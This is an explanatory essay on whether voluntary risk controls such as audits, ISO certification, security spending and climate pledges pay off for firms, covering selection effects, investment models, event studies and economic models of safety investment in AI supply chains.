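# Do early voluntary risk controls pay off for firms? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety investment

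## What an early voluntary control is, and what it means for one to pay off

A voluntary control is a measure that a firm adopts to reduce a risk when no law in force requires it. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) found from several decades of annual reports that most American public companies already paid outside auditors to check their accounts before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator that opened in 1934, required it. Firms have since adopted voluntary controls for pollution, worker safety and computer security. Researchers who study these controls mostly want to know whether the early spending brought benefits such as customers, cheaper loans, fewer accidents or a head start when rules arrived. The question is now pressing for artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable models decide for themselves how much to spend on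 safety beyond what the law requires.

A mandate is a law or binding rule that requires the control. An early adopter is a firm that has the control before a mandate arrives, or before most of its industry has it.

### Four examples

Intrusion detection software watches a hospital's network for signs of a break-in. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) estimated prices for six common security controls. Intrusion detection was the most expensive, at about $354.50 per user over three years, compared with $118 for a firewall and $90 for antivirus software. A hospital with 2,000 users would pay roughly $709,000. US law sets a baseline for hospital security spending (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), so only what a hospital does above that baseline counts as voluntary.

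American public companies must be audited, but private ones can choose among three levels of outside assurance (Ryan 2023, *When an audit isn't worth the cost*). One reason for a small private company to pay for an audit it could skip is that a bank may reasonably infer it is a safer borrower than a similar company that declined one.

A factory can hire an outside auditor to certify that its environmental management follows ISO 14001, a published set of procedures, or that its worker safety management follows OHSAS 18001 or its successor, ISO 45001.

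### Management system standards and certification

Much of the evidence on voluntary controls concerns management system standards, which the factory and the plant both rely on. These standards cover how an organisation works, whereas an ordinary technical standard covers a feature of a product, such as the shape of a plug, and can be checked by measuring it. *Management Systems Standards* (Castka and Corbett, 2013) traces the idea to the quality standard ISO 9000 in the 1980s. Large manufacturers had begun to inspect their suppliers' processes, so each supplier faced a separate audit from every customer. A shared standard, certified by one outside audit, was meant to replace these. Similar standards followed for the environment (ISO 14001), worker safety (OHSAS 18001) and information security (ISO 27001). By the end of 2012, more than 280,000 organisations in over 160 countries had adopted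 the environmental standard.

A firm that wants a certificate typically writes down its procedures, often with a consultant's help, and hires a certification body to audit them. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021), auditors of safety systems read the documents, interview managers and workers, and inspect the site. They return every year for a lighter check and every three years for a full one, and they can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Accreditation bodies inspect the certification bodies.

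The auditor confirms that sound procedures exist and that staff follow them. As Castka and Corbett stress, the certificate does not certify results, so a certified plant may pollute more than its uncertified neighbour. Adoption can also be symbolic, with a firm obtaining the certificate but changing little in daily practice. Researchers still like certificates because they have dates and an outside party vouches for them, whereas it is hard to establish from outside which firms really practise, say, lean production. The literature therefore covers certified systems more fully than controls that leave no public trace.

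### When the rules came

Four American mandates recur in the studies.

- The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments told power plants to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by more than half, in two phases, the first with reductions due by 1995 and the second starting in 2000, and told industry to reduce emissions of 189 toxic pollutants within ten years.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers of public companies assess their internal financial controls each year and, for larger companies, made the outside auditor report on those controls too.
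- State breach-disclosure laws, starting with California's in 2003, oblige organisations to tell people when an intruder has obtained their personal data.
- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required among much else that large banks run stress tests and set up risk committees on their boards.

The date when a control becomes compulsory can vary by state. California's breach notification law took effect on 1 July 2003 and covered unencrypted data about the state's residents, according to CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386*. Other states followed one by one, and Alabama was the last, in 2018, according to Dempsey, Saniuk-Heinig and colleagues, in *US State Data Breach Notification Chart*. For fifteen years, notifying customers of a breach could be compulsory in one state and voluntary in another. The duty still varies. Only 20 states set a deadline in days, according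 to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), and the rest use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

It also matters exactly what a mandate requires. A breach-disclosure law requires a hospital to report a break-in but not to buy intrusion detection. Intrusion detection remains voluntary, though the law strengthens the case for it by making a breach more embarrassing and more expensive. The Clean Air Act amendments likewise limited emissions without requiring ISO 14001, which did not yet exist. They did reward some early movers directly. Companies that began partial controls on toxic emissions before the deadlines could get extensions, according to EPA's summary, *Highlights of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (1991).

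### Three meanings of paying off

Saying that a voluntary control "pays off" can mean that it raises the firm's profit or market value, that it reduces incidents such as leaks, injuries or breaches, or that it leaves society better off after counting everyone's costs and benefits. A control can easily do one of these without the others, mainly because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside the firm and so are not counted in its profits.

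A hypothetical chemical plant has a 10% chance each year of a serious leak. A leak costs the plant $2 million in repairs and lost output, and costs its neighbours $8 million that they never recover. A detection system would cut the yearly chance to 4%. The plant would expect to save 6% of $2 million, or $120,000 a year, and society would expect to save 6% of $10 million, or $600,000. If the system costs $300,000 a year, installing it loses the plant $180,000 a year on average and gains society $300,000.

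Suppose the same plant instead buys a certificate for $50,000 a year, changes nothing on the factory floor, and wins a contract worth $200,000 in profit from a customer who insists on certified suppliers. The plant gains $150,000, but its leaks continue as before. If a rival would otherwise have won the contract and earned the same profit on it, society loses the $50,000 spent on the certificate.

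| Control | Change in the plant's yearly profit | Yearly chance of a leak | Society's yearly net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection system at $300,000 | −$180,000 | 10% → 4% | +$300,000 |
| The same system at $1 million | −$880,000 | 10% → 4% | −$400,000 |
| Certificate at $50,000, with a new contract | +$150,000 | 10% → 10% | −$50,000 |

If a study reports only that a control reduced incidents, the control may still belong in the middle row, because it can work as its makers promised and cost more than it is worth to anybody.

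Because leaks are rare, a plant without the detection system has about a 35% chance of going ten years without one (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), compared with about 66% for a plant with the system. So about a third of the plants that saved money by not installing it will appear, after a decade, to have made the right choice. The rarer and larger the loss, the longer a study must run, or the more firms it must cover, to detect the benefit.

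Real controls also pay off in some ways and not others, sometimes even within a single sense of the term. Carrillo Labella, Fort and Parras Rosa examined the accounts of 374 small and medium-sized Spanish food companies from 2013 to 2015 and linked ISO 14001 to higher sales, especially exports, but not to higher profits. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, reports that among 2,386 US hospitals over five years, those that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures and got more protection for their money than those that invested in response to one. Johnson adds that patients suffer less harm, which would make the investment pay off in all three senses, though this claim seems to be an inference from the lower failure rate.

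### The selection effect

Every figure of this kind is hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt a voluntary control, and those that do were often different to begin with. A selection effect is a difference between adopters and other firms that existed before adoption, and it arises because better, richer or safer firms choose to adopt.

Differences in which plants adopt a control can make it appear to work when it has no effect. Suppose there are 200 plants of equal size. Half are well run and have 2 injuries a year each, and half are badly run and have 6. A safety certificate has no effect on injuries. Sixty of the well-run plants get it, since they already do most of what it requires and the audit costs them little, but only 20 of the badly run plants do.

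The 80 certified plants have 60 × 2 + 20 × 6 = 240 injuries, or 3.0 each. The 120 uncertified plants have 40 × 2 + 80 × 6 = 560, or about 4.7 each. Certified plants therefore average 36% fewer injuries, and a buyer looking for a safe supplier could sensibly use that comparison. But certification caused none of the difference, so a plant manager who expected it to cut the plant's injuries by 36% would see no reduction.

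*ISO 14001 certification and financial performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Molina-Azorín and Dick, 2011) compared 268 certified firms in Spain's Basque Country with 7,232 uncertified ones over 2000–2005. The certified firms earned an average return on assets (profit as a share of everything the firm owns) of 5.91%, against 4.32% for the others. But they earned about 6.2% in the years before certification and 5.56% in the years after, so their advantage existed before they certified and, if anything, shrank afterward.

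Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A company with a bad accident record may seek certification because its customers or insurers are complaining, and a raw comparison with uncertified companies will then make a useful control look ineffective.

### Study designs that reduce the problem

The weakest studies follow only adopters and report that they improved. Aba and Badar (2013), in *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications*, criticise one such study, which found changes in assets and returns after ISO 9000 certification but had no uncertified companies for comparison, so economy-wide changes might explain the results. Surveys that ask managers whether certification helped are not much better, since the managers who answer often ran the project.

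A matched comparison sets adopters beside non-adopters that were similar beforehand. In the invented example, comparing well-run plants only with other well-run plants gives 2 injuries in each group, and the false effect disappears. But matching removes only the differences the researcher matches on. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues paired 98 newly certified firms with 98 uncertified ones in the same sector and of nearly the same size (119 employees on average against 121). The certifying firms were still about two percentage points more profitable when they were certified. The researchers found no significant change in this gap afterwards, which indicated that it came from differences that sector and size had not captured.

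That second step is the idea behind difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters with the change in non-adopters over the same period. A fixed advantage drops out because it is there both before and after. The method assumes that without the control both groups would have moved in parallel. Suppose the well-run plants in the example were improving anyway, from 2 injuries to 1, while the badly run ones stayed at 6. Average injuries would then fall from 3.0 to 2.25 at certified plants and from 4.67 to 4.33 at uncertified plants, and the worthless certificate would wrongly appear to prevent about 0.4 injuries per plant. The Basque figures suggest that this problem can arise in practice. Firms that had not yet certified were 1.7 points more profitable than never-certified firms in 2000 and 3.0 points more profitable in 2004. The comparison is rough because firms left the first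 group as they certified, but the gap widened even though neither group was certified.

Combining matching with a comparison of changes over time is better than using either alone. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) did this with certification records from 1995 to 2016 and US government injury data. It found a selection effect, in that OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. It then used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one whose observable traits made it about as likely to certify, and compared changes over time within the matched sample. Certification still cut injury and illness cases by 20%. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel) likewise found that US factories that adopted ISO 14001 already polluted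 less and that certification then reduced their pollution further. The evidence on profits is more mixed. *The selection and treatment effects of ISO 14001* (Carrillo-Labella, Fort and Saïsset, 2026) studied 255 Spanish olive-oil producers and found that financially stronger firms were likelier to certify, and that certification then raised return on equity but not return on assets.

Other researchers model the choice to adopt a control. Kwon and Johnson add a correction for self-selection to their estimates for hospitals, but it helps only as far as their model of that choice is right. Event studies, which measure how a share price moves around an announcement, avoid part of the self-selection problem because the price already reflects the firm's long-standing strengths.

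A change in the law can be more informative than any of these adjustments, because firms did not choose its timing. The United Kingdom once required small private companies to have audits and then let them opt out. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) looks at companies that were audited under both regimes, so the checking stayed the same but was now voluntary. Their credit ratings went up, while the ratings of companies that dropped the audit went down. Lennox, writing for ISCA, the Singapore accountants' institute, argues that lenders had been missing useful information while audits were compulsory. If that is right, the selection that makes it hard to tell whether a control prevents harm can also be the source of the firm's profit, because a voluntary audit sets a good borrower apart from worse ones that avoid it.

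## Economic models of when adopting early should pay

A lender may reward a firm for a voluntary audit, but most decisions about a control start with a simpler comparison of its cost with the losses it prevents. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, used this comparison to work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data such as a customer list. They note that the same reasoning can apply to other assets.

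### How much to spend on the firm's own losses

The model has three inputs. The threat t is the chance that someone attacks the data, the vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and λ is what a breach costs the firm. Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, so the firm's expected loss without that spending is vL. Spending z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), the security breach probability function. They assume each extra dollar lowers this chance by less than the last, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

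The firm's expected net gain from spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and it is largest at the amount z* where

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1.

Here S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar spent. Under this condition, the firm should stop spending when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount to spend under two families of formulas for S: v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, that amount is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If β is 1 in the first family, the ceiling drops to 25%.

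Suppose an online retailer has a 50% chance of an attack each year, an attack would succeed 40% of the time, and a breach would cost $4 million. Then L is $2 million and the expected loss is $800,000 a year. In the first family, with β = 1 and α = 0.00002, the first $50,000 of spending halves the risk. The best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. Since αvL is 16, this comes to 3/0.00002, or $150,000, about 19% of the original expected loss. With that spending, an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the expected loss falls to $200,000 a year.

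### When part of the loss falls on outsiders

If a breach also costs the retailer's customers $12 million in fraud and lost time, which they never recover, the retailer's calculation does not change. A planner who counted everyone's losses would use an L of $8 million instead of $2 million, and the same formula would give $350,000.

| Yearly spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Retailer's spending plus expected loss | Customers' expected loss | Total |
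|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $800,000 | $2,400,000 | $3,200,000 |
| $150,000 | 10% | $350,000 | $600,000 | $950,000 |
| $350,000 | 5% | $450,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

Raising security spending from $150,000 to $350,000 would cost the retailer a net $100,000 a year and save its customers $300,000. If a law made the retailer compensate customers in full for their losses, it would spend the $350,000 even without a security rule.

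Compensation has a limit, though, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the retailer is worth $4 million and a breach could do $400 million of damage, its owners can lose only $4 million, so $150,000 is still their best choice.

### How far the 37% ceiling can be trusted

People sometimes treat the ceiling as a rule of thumb, so its conditions matter. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended it to a large class of breach functions. For the ceiling to hold, it is enough that each additional dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did.

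To prove this, let x be the share of the original risk that remains at the best spending level z*, so that S(z*, v) = xv. At that level, the last dollar lowers the breach probability by 1/L, which is a share 1/(xvL) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share of the risk remaining at the time, so z* dollars cut the risk by a factor of at least e^(z*/(xvL)). The actual factor is 1/x, so taking logarithms gives z* ≤ vL × x ln(1/x). Since x ln(1/x) is never more than 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

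Some controls don't meet the condition. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending enough. He constructed breach functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and still call for spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one assumption about smoothness, the figure rose to nearly 100%. In those cases, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so there is little reason to stop halfway. Spending above the ceiling can also make sense when a control can't be bought in smaller amounts. If the only control available costs $700,000 and removes an $800,000 expected loss, the firm should buy it.

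Greater vulnerability does not always justify more spending either. In the second family, with L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending pays only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the data are already safe enough, and above it modest spending barely reduces the risk. A firm that adopts nothing may therefore be reckless, or it may have judged correctly that enough protection to make a difference would cost too much.

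Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. They assume that the firm cares only about average outcomes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic when one loss could be immense. A risk-averse firm would spend more. Their model also covers a single period and has no customers or regulator to respond to the firm's investment, so it cannot show any advantage from moving first.

### Can a stricter rule raise profits?

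In the retailer example, a law requiring $350,000 of spending would lower profit by $100,000. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict environmental rules can instead raise profits, a claim now called the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often material that the firm bought but didn't use. A demanding rule makes managers look for this waste, and the new process they develop may save more than the rule costs.

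Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year that if a firm knows its options and has picked the most profitable one, a rule that removes some of them cannot raise its profits. Such a firm would already be using any cleaner process that saved money. They accepted that some firms find savings after a rule arrives, but thought these were usually small compared with the cost of complying. They also distrusted the case studies behind the hypothesis, because among so many regulated firms a few will come out ahead even if the typical firm does not.

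The two sides disagree mostly about how often managers overlook profitable controls. If managers often do, a firm that looks for such controls before the law requires them should find savings its rivals have missed. If such oversights are rare, firms have already adopted the profitable controls, and most of the remaining voluntary ones will lose money. Neither argument depends on how customers, lenders or rivals react to a control, but their reactions can make early adoption profitable even if it uncovers no waste.

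### Signals, pre-emption and rivals' costs

A control can signal quality when it costs a good firm less than a bad one. Suppose an audit costs a company with tidy books $10,000 and a company with messy books $40,000, and banks cut the interest bill of any audited borrower by $25,000. The tidy company gains $15,000 by volunteering, while the messy one would lose $15,000 and so doesn't volunteer. Banks can then tell them apart, even if the audit doesn't improve anyone's bookkeeping. As Lennox argued of Britain's compulsory audits, the signal disappears if the law makes everyone buy an audit. It also disappears if messy companies can get a lenient audit for $20,000, because both kinds of company would then buy one, and banks that can't tell them apart have no reason to give the discount.

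A second possible gain from adopting early is forestalling a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in 2000, starting from the fact that campaigning for a law takes supporters' time and money. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $12 million to residents and cost an industry $10 million, and the campaign to pass it would cost the residents $5 million. They would campaign and end up $7 million better off. But if the industry first makes voluntary cuts that cost it $4 million and are worth $8 million to the residents, the law would add only $4 million in benefits for them. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign. The industry saves $6 million, and the residents are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won.

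This is hard in an industry with many firms, because each would like the others to pay for the cuts. It should be easier where a few large companies dominate.

An early adopter can also gain by doing the opposite and inviting a rule that it already meets. For example, suppose a paint maker has removed a harmful solvent that its rivals still use. A ban would cost the paint maker nothing and add $2 to the cost of each rival's tin. If the rivals raise their prices by $1.50, the paint maker can charge about $1.50 more as well. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives, since a company that cares about the harm and one that wants to hurt its competitors would both ask for the ban.

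### The value of adopting early

These gains and costs fit into one expression:

V = −C + R + G + pA

- V is the value to the firm of adopting the control now instead of waiting.
- C is the extra cost of adopting now.
- R is the fall in the firm's own expected losses, which is [v − S(z, v)]L in Gordon and Loeb's terms.
- G is the extra profit from sales and cheaper finance, including any signalling gain.
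- p is the probability that a mandate arrives within the period the firm is planning for.
- A is the advantage that an early adopter then has over a firm that waited. It includes the cost of rushed compliance that the early adopter avoids and the business it takes from rivals who are still catching up.

Suppose the retailer is considering raising its security spending from $150,000 to $350,000. C is $200,000 and R is $100,000. If certification brings in $40,000 of new profit, and there is a 30% chance of a mandate that would give the retailer a $300,000 advantage, V is −200,000 + 100,000 + 40,000 + 90,000, or $30,000. Without the chance of a mandate, V would be −$60,000. The $300,000 that customers save counts toward V only to the extent that customers notice their greater safety and pay for it through G.

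A can be negative, for example when a factory installs one kind of filter and a later law requires another. The factory then has to pay for two filters, while a rival that waited pays for one.

The expression also assumes the firm cannot influence p, but adopting early can pre-empt a strict law. If adoption lowers the probability of that law from 40% to 10%, the firm gains a further 30% of what the law would have cost it. Adoption can also raise p, because a working example makes it harder for the rest of the industry to argue that the control is impractical.

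### Two models of AI supply chains

Often one company trains a general AI model and another adapts it to a particular use. Both can spend on safety, but each would prefer the other to pay. Two recent game-theoretic models of this arrangement differ on whether a weak rule can do harm.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one model provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies running a booking chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add their own safety training, and compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money, and more training makes them rarer, by the same formula as Gordon and Loeb's first family.

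Each firm adds to the safety the provider has supplied until it reaches a target level. That target is higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain to the firm but only a transfer within the industry. With five firms selling close substitutes (a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 means identical products) and β equal to 1, the firms' target under Tsoy's formulas is about 1.9 times the level that is best for the industry.

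Competition does not always produce more safety, however. Adding competitors also shrinks each firm's profit, and in Tsoy's model the firms' target falls as their number grows. The level that is best for the industry is also a low standard, since it ignores harm to consumers that the firms never pay for.

The provider's incentives are weaker. Its training helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more training, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others. If the provider charges subscriptions, has half the bargaining power, and produces training data that are moderately useful to the firms (a transfer parameter of 0.5), it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms are still topping up the provider's training, they make up this shortfall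 themselves, so safety costs more but does not fall.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors. Like Gordon and Loeb's, it leaves out catastrophic risks, so its finding about competing firms should not be applied to dangers that would mostly fall on people outside the market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider one general developer and one specialist. The two agree on how to split the revenue, then the developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist raises it further. Revenue grows with the final level, and each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds. Setting the cost and revenue parameters to 1 and splitting the revenue evenly gives these outcomes:

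| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule requires slightly less safety than the companies were already providing, yet safety falls. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the safety work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

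The strong rule on both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. Each company gains because the rule binds the other one. This is consistent with Palmer, Oates and Portney, whose argument concerns a single firm choosing among its own options. A voluntary agreement to reach the same levels would not hold, because once the developer had built to 0.50, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250, leaving the developer with 0.125. Expecting this, the developer would not build to 0.50. Companies in this position might reasonably ask for regulation for reasons other than hurting rivals.

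In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of quadratic costs and to the fact that they don't model downstream competition and bargaining directly. Two more specific assumptions seem to explain most of the difference.

One difference between Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's is how the downstream company responds to a less safe AI system. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when no rule binds the downstream specialist, it adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts back lowers the final level of safety and loses revenue. A weak rule removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms already make up the difference because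 they are aiming for a fixed target, so a rule set below that target changes nothing.

The other difference is when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the developer settles its share of revenue before it builds, so it can later shift costs to the specialist without reducing that share. In Tsoy's, the provider builds first and negotiates afterwards. If it skimps on safety, its customers have to spend more on it themselves, so the AI model is worth less to them and the fee falls.

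Neither economic model has been fitted to data from real companies. A regulator choosing between them for a given market would need to know whether companies that build on AI models do more safety work when the model they buy is worse, and whether they sign their contracts before or after they can test it.

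## How investors and lenders react when a firm adopts a control

Share prices provide an estimate of V, the unobservable value to a firm of adopting a control now instead of waiting. When a listed company announces a control, investors will pay less for its shares if they expect the control to cost more than it earns, and more if they expect the reverse. An event study measures this change in price. Loan terms provide a second estimate, from banks, which often know more about a company than its shareholders do.

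### How an event study works

Researchers begin by finding the day on which the news reached investors, and they discard announcements that coincided with other important news, such as quarterly earnings. They then work out how the share normally moves with the market, often from about 250 trading days before the announcement, by fitting the line

R = α + β × M

R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return that day, and α is the share's average return when the market's return is zero. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, so a share with a β of 1.2 typically rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return the line predicts. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days because news may leak early or come out after the exchange has closed.

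Suppose a cement company with an α of 0.02% and a β of 1.2 pledges on Tuesday to cut its emissions.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.40% | −0.22% |
| Tuesday | −0.30% | −0.34% | −1.00% | −0.66% |
| Wednesday | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.30% | −0.20% |

The abnormal returns add up to −1.08%. If the company was worth $20 billion, its shareholders are $216 million poorer than if its shares had followed the market.

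One company's result means little, because other news also moves its share price. If that news typically moves the price by 1.5% a day, the typical movement over three days is about 2.6% (1.5 × √3), more than twice the apparent effect of the pledge. Averaging across 58 companies reduces this noise to about 0.34%, so chance would rarely produce an average fall of 1%. With 16 companies the noise is still 0.65%, so chance could more easily produce a fall that large.

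Share prices also respond only to news. Let V be a percentage of the company's market value, q₀ the probability that investors gave before the announcement to the company's really carrying out the control, and q₁ the probability they give afterwards. Then

abnormal return = (q₁ − q₀) × V

If carrying out the pledge would cost the cement company 1.5% of its value, and investors raise their estimate of the probability that it will do so from 10% to 80%, the share price falls by 1.05%. If they had already put the probability at 70%, the price falls by only 0.15%. A small reaction can therefore mean that the control hardly affects profits, that investors already expected it, or that they doubt the company will carry it out.

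The result reflects what investors expected on the day, and they can be wrong. It leaves out harm to outsiders, except where investors think the company will have to pay for it. An announcement may also change their opinion of the managers, and the formula does not account for this.

### Joining a climate programme

In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a programme called Climate Leaders. Companies that joined agreed to measure their greenhouse gas emissions, with the EPA's help, and then set a target for reducing them within five to ten years. Federal law did not limit most of these gases, so the commitment was voluntary.

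Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, studied what happened to the shares of companies that joined, and of those that later announced their targets. For comparison, they included companies that endorsed the principles of Ceres, a network of environmental groups. The ten principles include cutting pollution and reporting progress every year, but set no numerical targets. They also tracked portfolios of each company's rivals in the same industry.

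| Announcement | Companies | Average abnormal return over three days | Shares that rose and fell | Average for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.00% | 19 rose, 39 fell | +0.05% |
| Set an emissions target | 16 | −1.13% | 4 rose, 12 fell | −0.52% |
| Endorsed the Ceres principles | 19 | +0.45% | 12 rose, 7 fell | −0.08% |

The first two falls are statistically significant and the Ceres rise is not. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that the Ceres principles are too general for investors to estimate the cost of following them.

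These figures leave out the last four months of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices swing wildly. Including those months shrinks the average for all three kinds of announcement combined from −0.73% to −0.20%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the researchers' main test. Leaving out such a volatile period is defensible, but the 1% figure is less certain than it looks.

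Keele and DeHart (2011), in *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders*, studied the same programme and found a statistically insignificant average gain of 0.56% on the day of the announcement. The companies had significant losses in two of the three longer periods studied. The size of the measured reaction therefore depends on which days a researcher counts, but neither study found that joining raised share prices.

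The losses were largest at companies whose market value was high relative to the book value of their assets, which usually means that investors are paying for expected growth, and at companies whose rules restrict shareholders' rights. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn used an index that counts up to 18 such restrictions, and each additional one was associated with a further fall of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Shares also fell further when newspapers were writing less about climate change. Companies in industries that burn a lot of fossil fuel lost no more than others.

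If joining lowered the share price, managers must have had other reasons to join. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that, compared with their industry rivals, the companies that joined had received more shareholder proposals on climate change, had weaker shareholder rights, and already had better environmental records. They concluded that some managers were responding to activists, and others were free to pursue a cause their shareholders would not have chosen. But activists can directly account for only a few cases, since just 7 of the 74 companies in the full sample of joiners had faced a climate proposal.

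Investors may also have taken spending on emission cuts as a sign that a fast-growing company had run short of better projects. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this reaction from a reaction to the cost of the programme.

Rivals' shares did not react when a company joined, but when a company set a target, 13 of the 15 rival portfolios fell. Investors may have taken a specific target as a sign that regulation of the whole industry was more likely, in which case adoption raised p, the probability of a mandate. Shares in the company that set the target still fell about twice as far as its rivals' shares, so investors did not expect it to gain an advantage by raising rivals' costs.

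### Certificates and emission pledges

Some other environmental announcements did raise share prices. *An empirical investigation of environmental performance and the market value* (Jacobs, Singhal and Subramanian, 2010) covers 417 announcements of companies' own initiatives and 363 of awards and certificates from outside bodies. Neither group moved share prices on average, but three categories within them did, according to *Corporate environmentalism can both help, hurt stock performance* (Dixon, 2010). Over two days, shares rose 0.77% after ISO 14001 certification and 0.46% after gifts to environmental causes, and fell 0.95% after voluntary emission cuts.

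Testing ten independent categories at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The chance of three or more is only about 1%, so luck could explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain all of them.

The ISO 14001 gain is the most doubtful. *The effect of ISO 14001 certification announcements on stock performance* (Paulraj and de Jong, 2011) compared 140 American companies that announced the certificate with matched companies that did not, and found that share prices fell. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn cite a 2009 study by Joaquín Cañón-de-Francia and Concepción Garcés-Ayerbe in which the losses came at companies that polluted less and did less business abroad. The link to foreign business would make sense if the certificate's main use is to satisfy foreign customers, as the higher exports of certified Spanish food companies suggest,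 because a company without such customers would pay for the audit and get little back.

Researchers have since used language models to search news archives for climate pledges, which gives them much larger samples, but their results conflict. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 2,417 targets that companies worldwide announced between 2006 and 2023, and found an average abnormal return of −0.235% over five days. They note that two earlier studies, of 90 and 32 companies, found no reaction. By the rough arithmetic used for the cement company, noise over five days would be about 0.35% for 90 companies and 0.6% for 32, so neither study could have detected an effect this small.

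*Corporate Green Pledges* (Bauer, Huber and colleagues, 2024) looked only at American companies, from 2005 to 2023, and found instead that a pledge raised the share price by 0.14% to 0.31% on the day, and that the gain lasted. *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns*, by Lukas Schnabel, Stefan Hock and two colleagues, covers 188 American announcements from 2018 to 2024 and reports a gain of 0.65% over five days, or about $490 million for the average company.

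| Study | Announcements | Where and when | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn | 16 targets | US, 2002–2008 | −1.13% over three days |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,417 targets | Worldwide, 2006–2023 | −0.24% over five days |
| Bauer and colleagues | 8,320 pledges | US, 2005–2023 | +0.14% to +0.31% on the day |
| *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns* | 188 carbon goals | US, 2018–2024 | +0.65% over five days |

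The two teams probably disagree partly because they counted different announcements. Jiang and colleagues required the headline to give a target year, and dropped any announcement within five days of an earnings report. Bauer and colleagues accepted any new, actionable commitment in a news text, including earnings announcements. Only about 8% of listed American companies had made a pledge, so the 8,320 events in the Bauer study must include many repeat pledges. The gain that study found was statistically significant only for the largest companies and the heaviest emitters.

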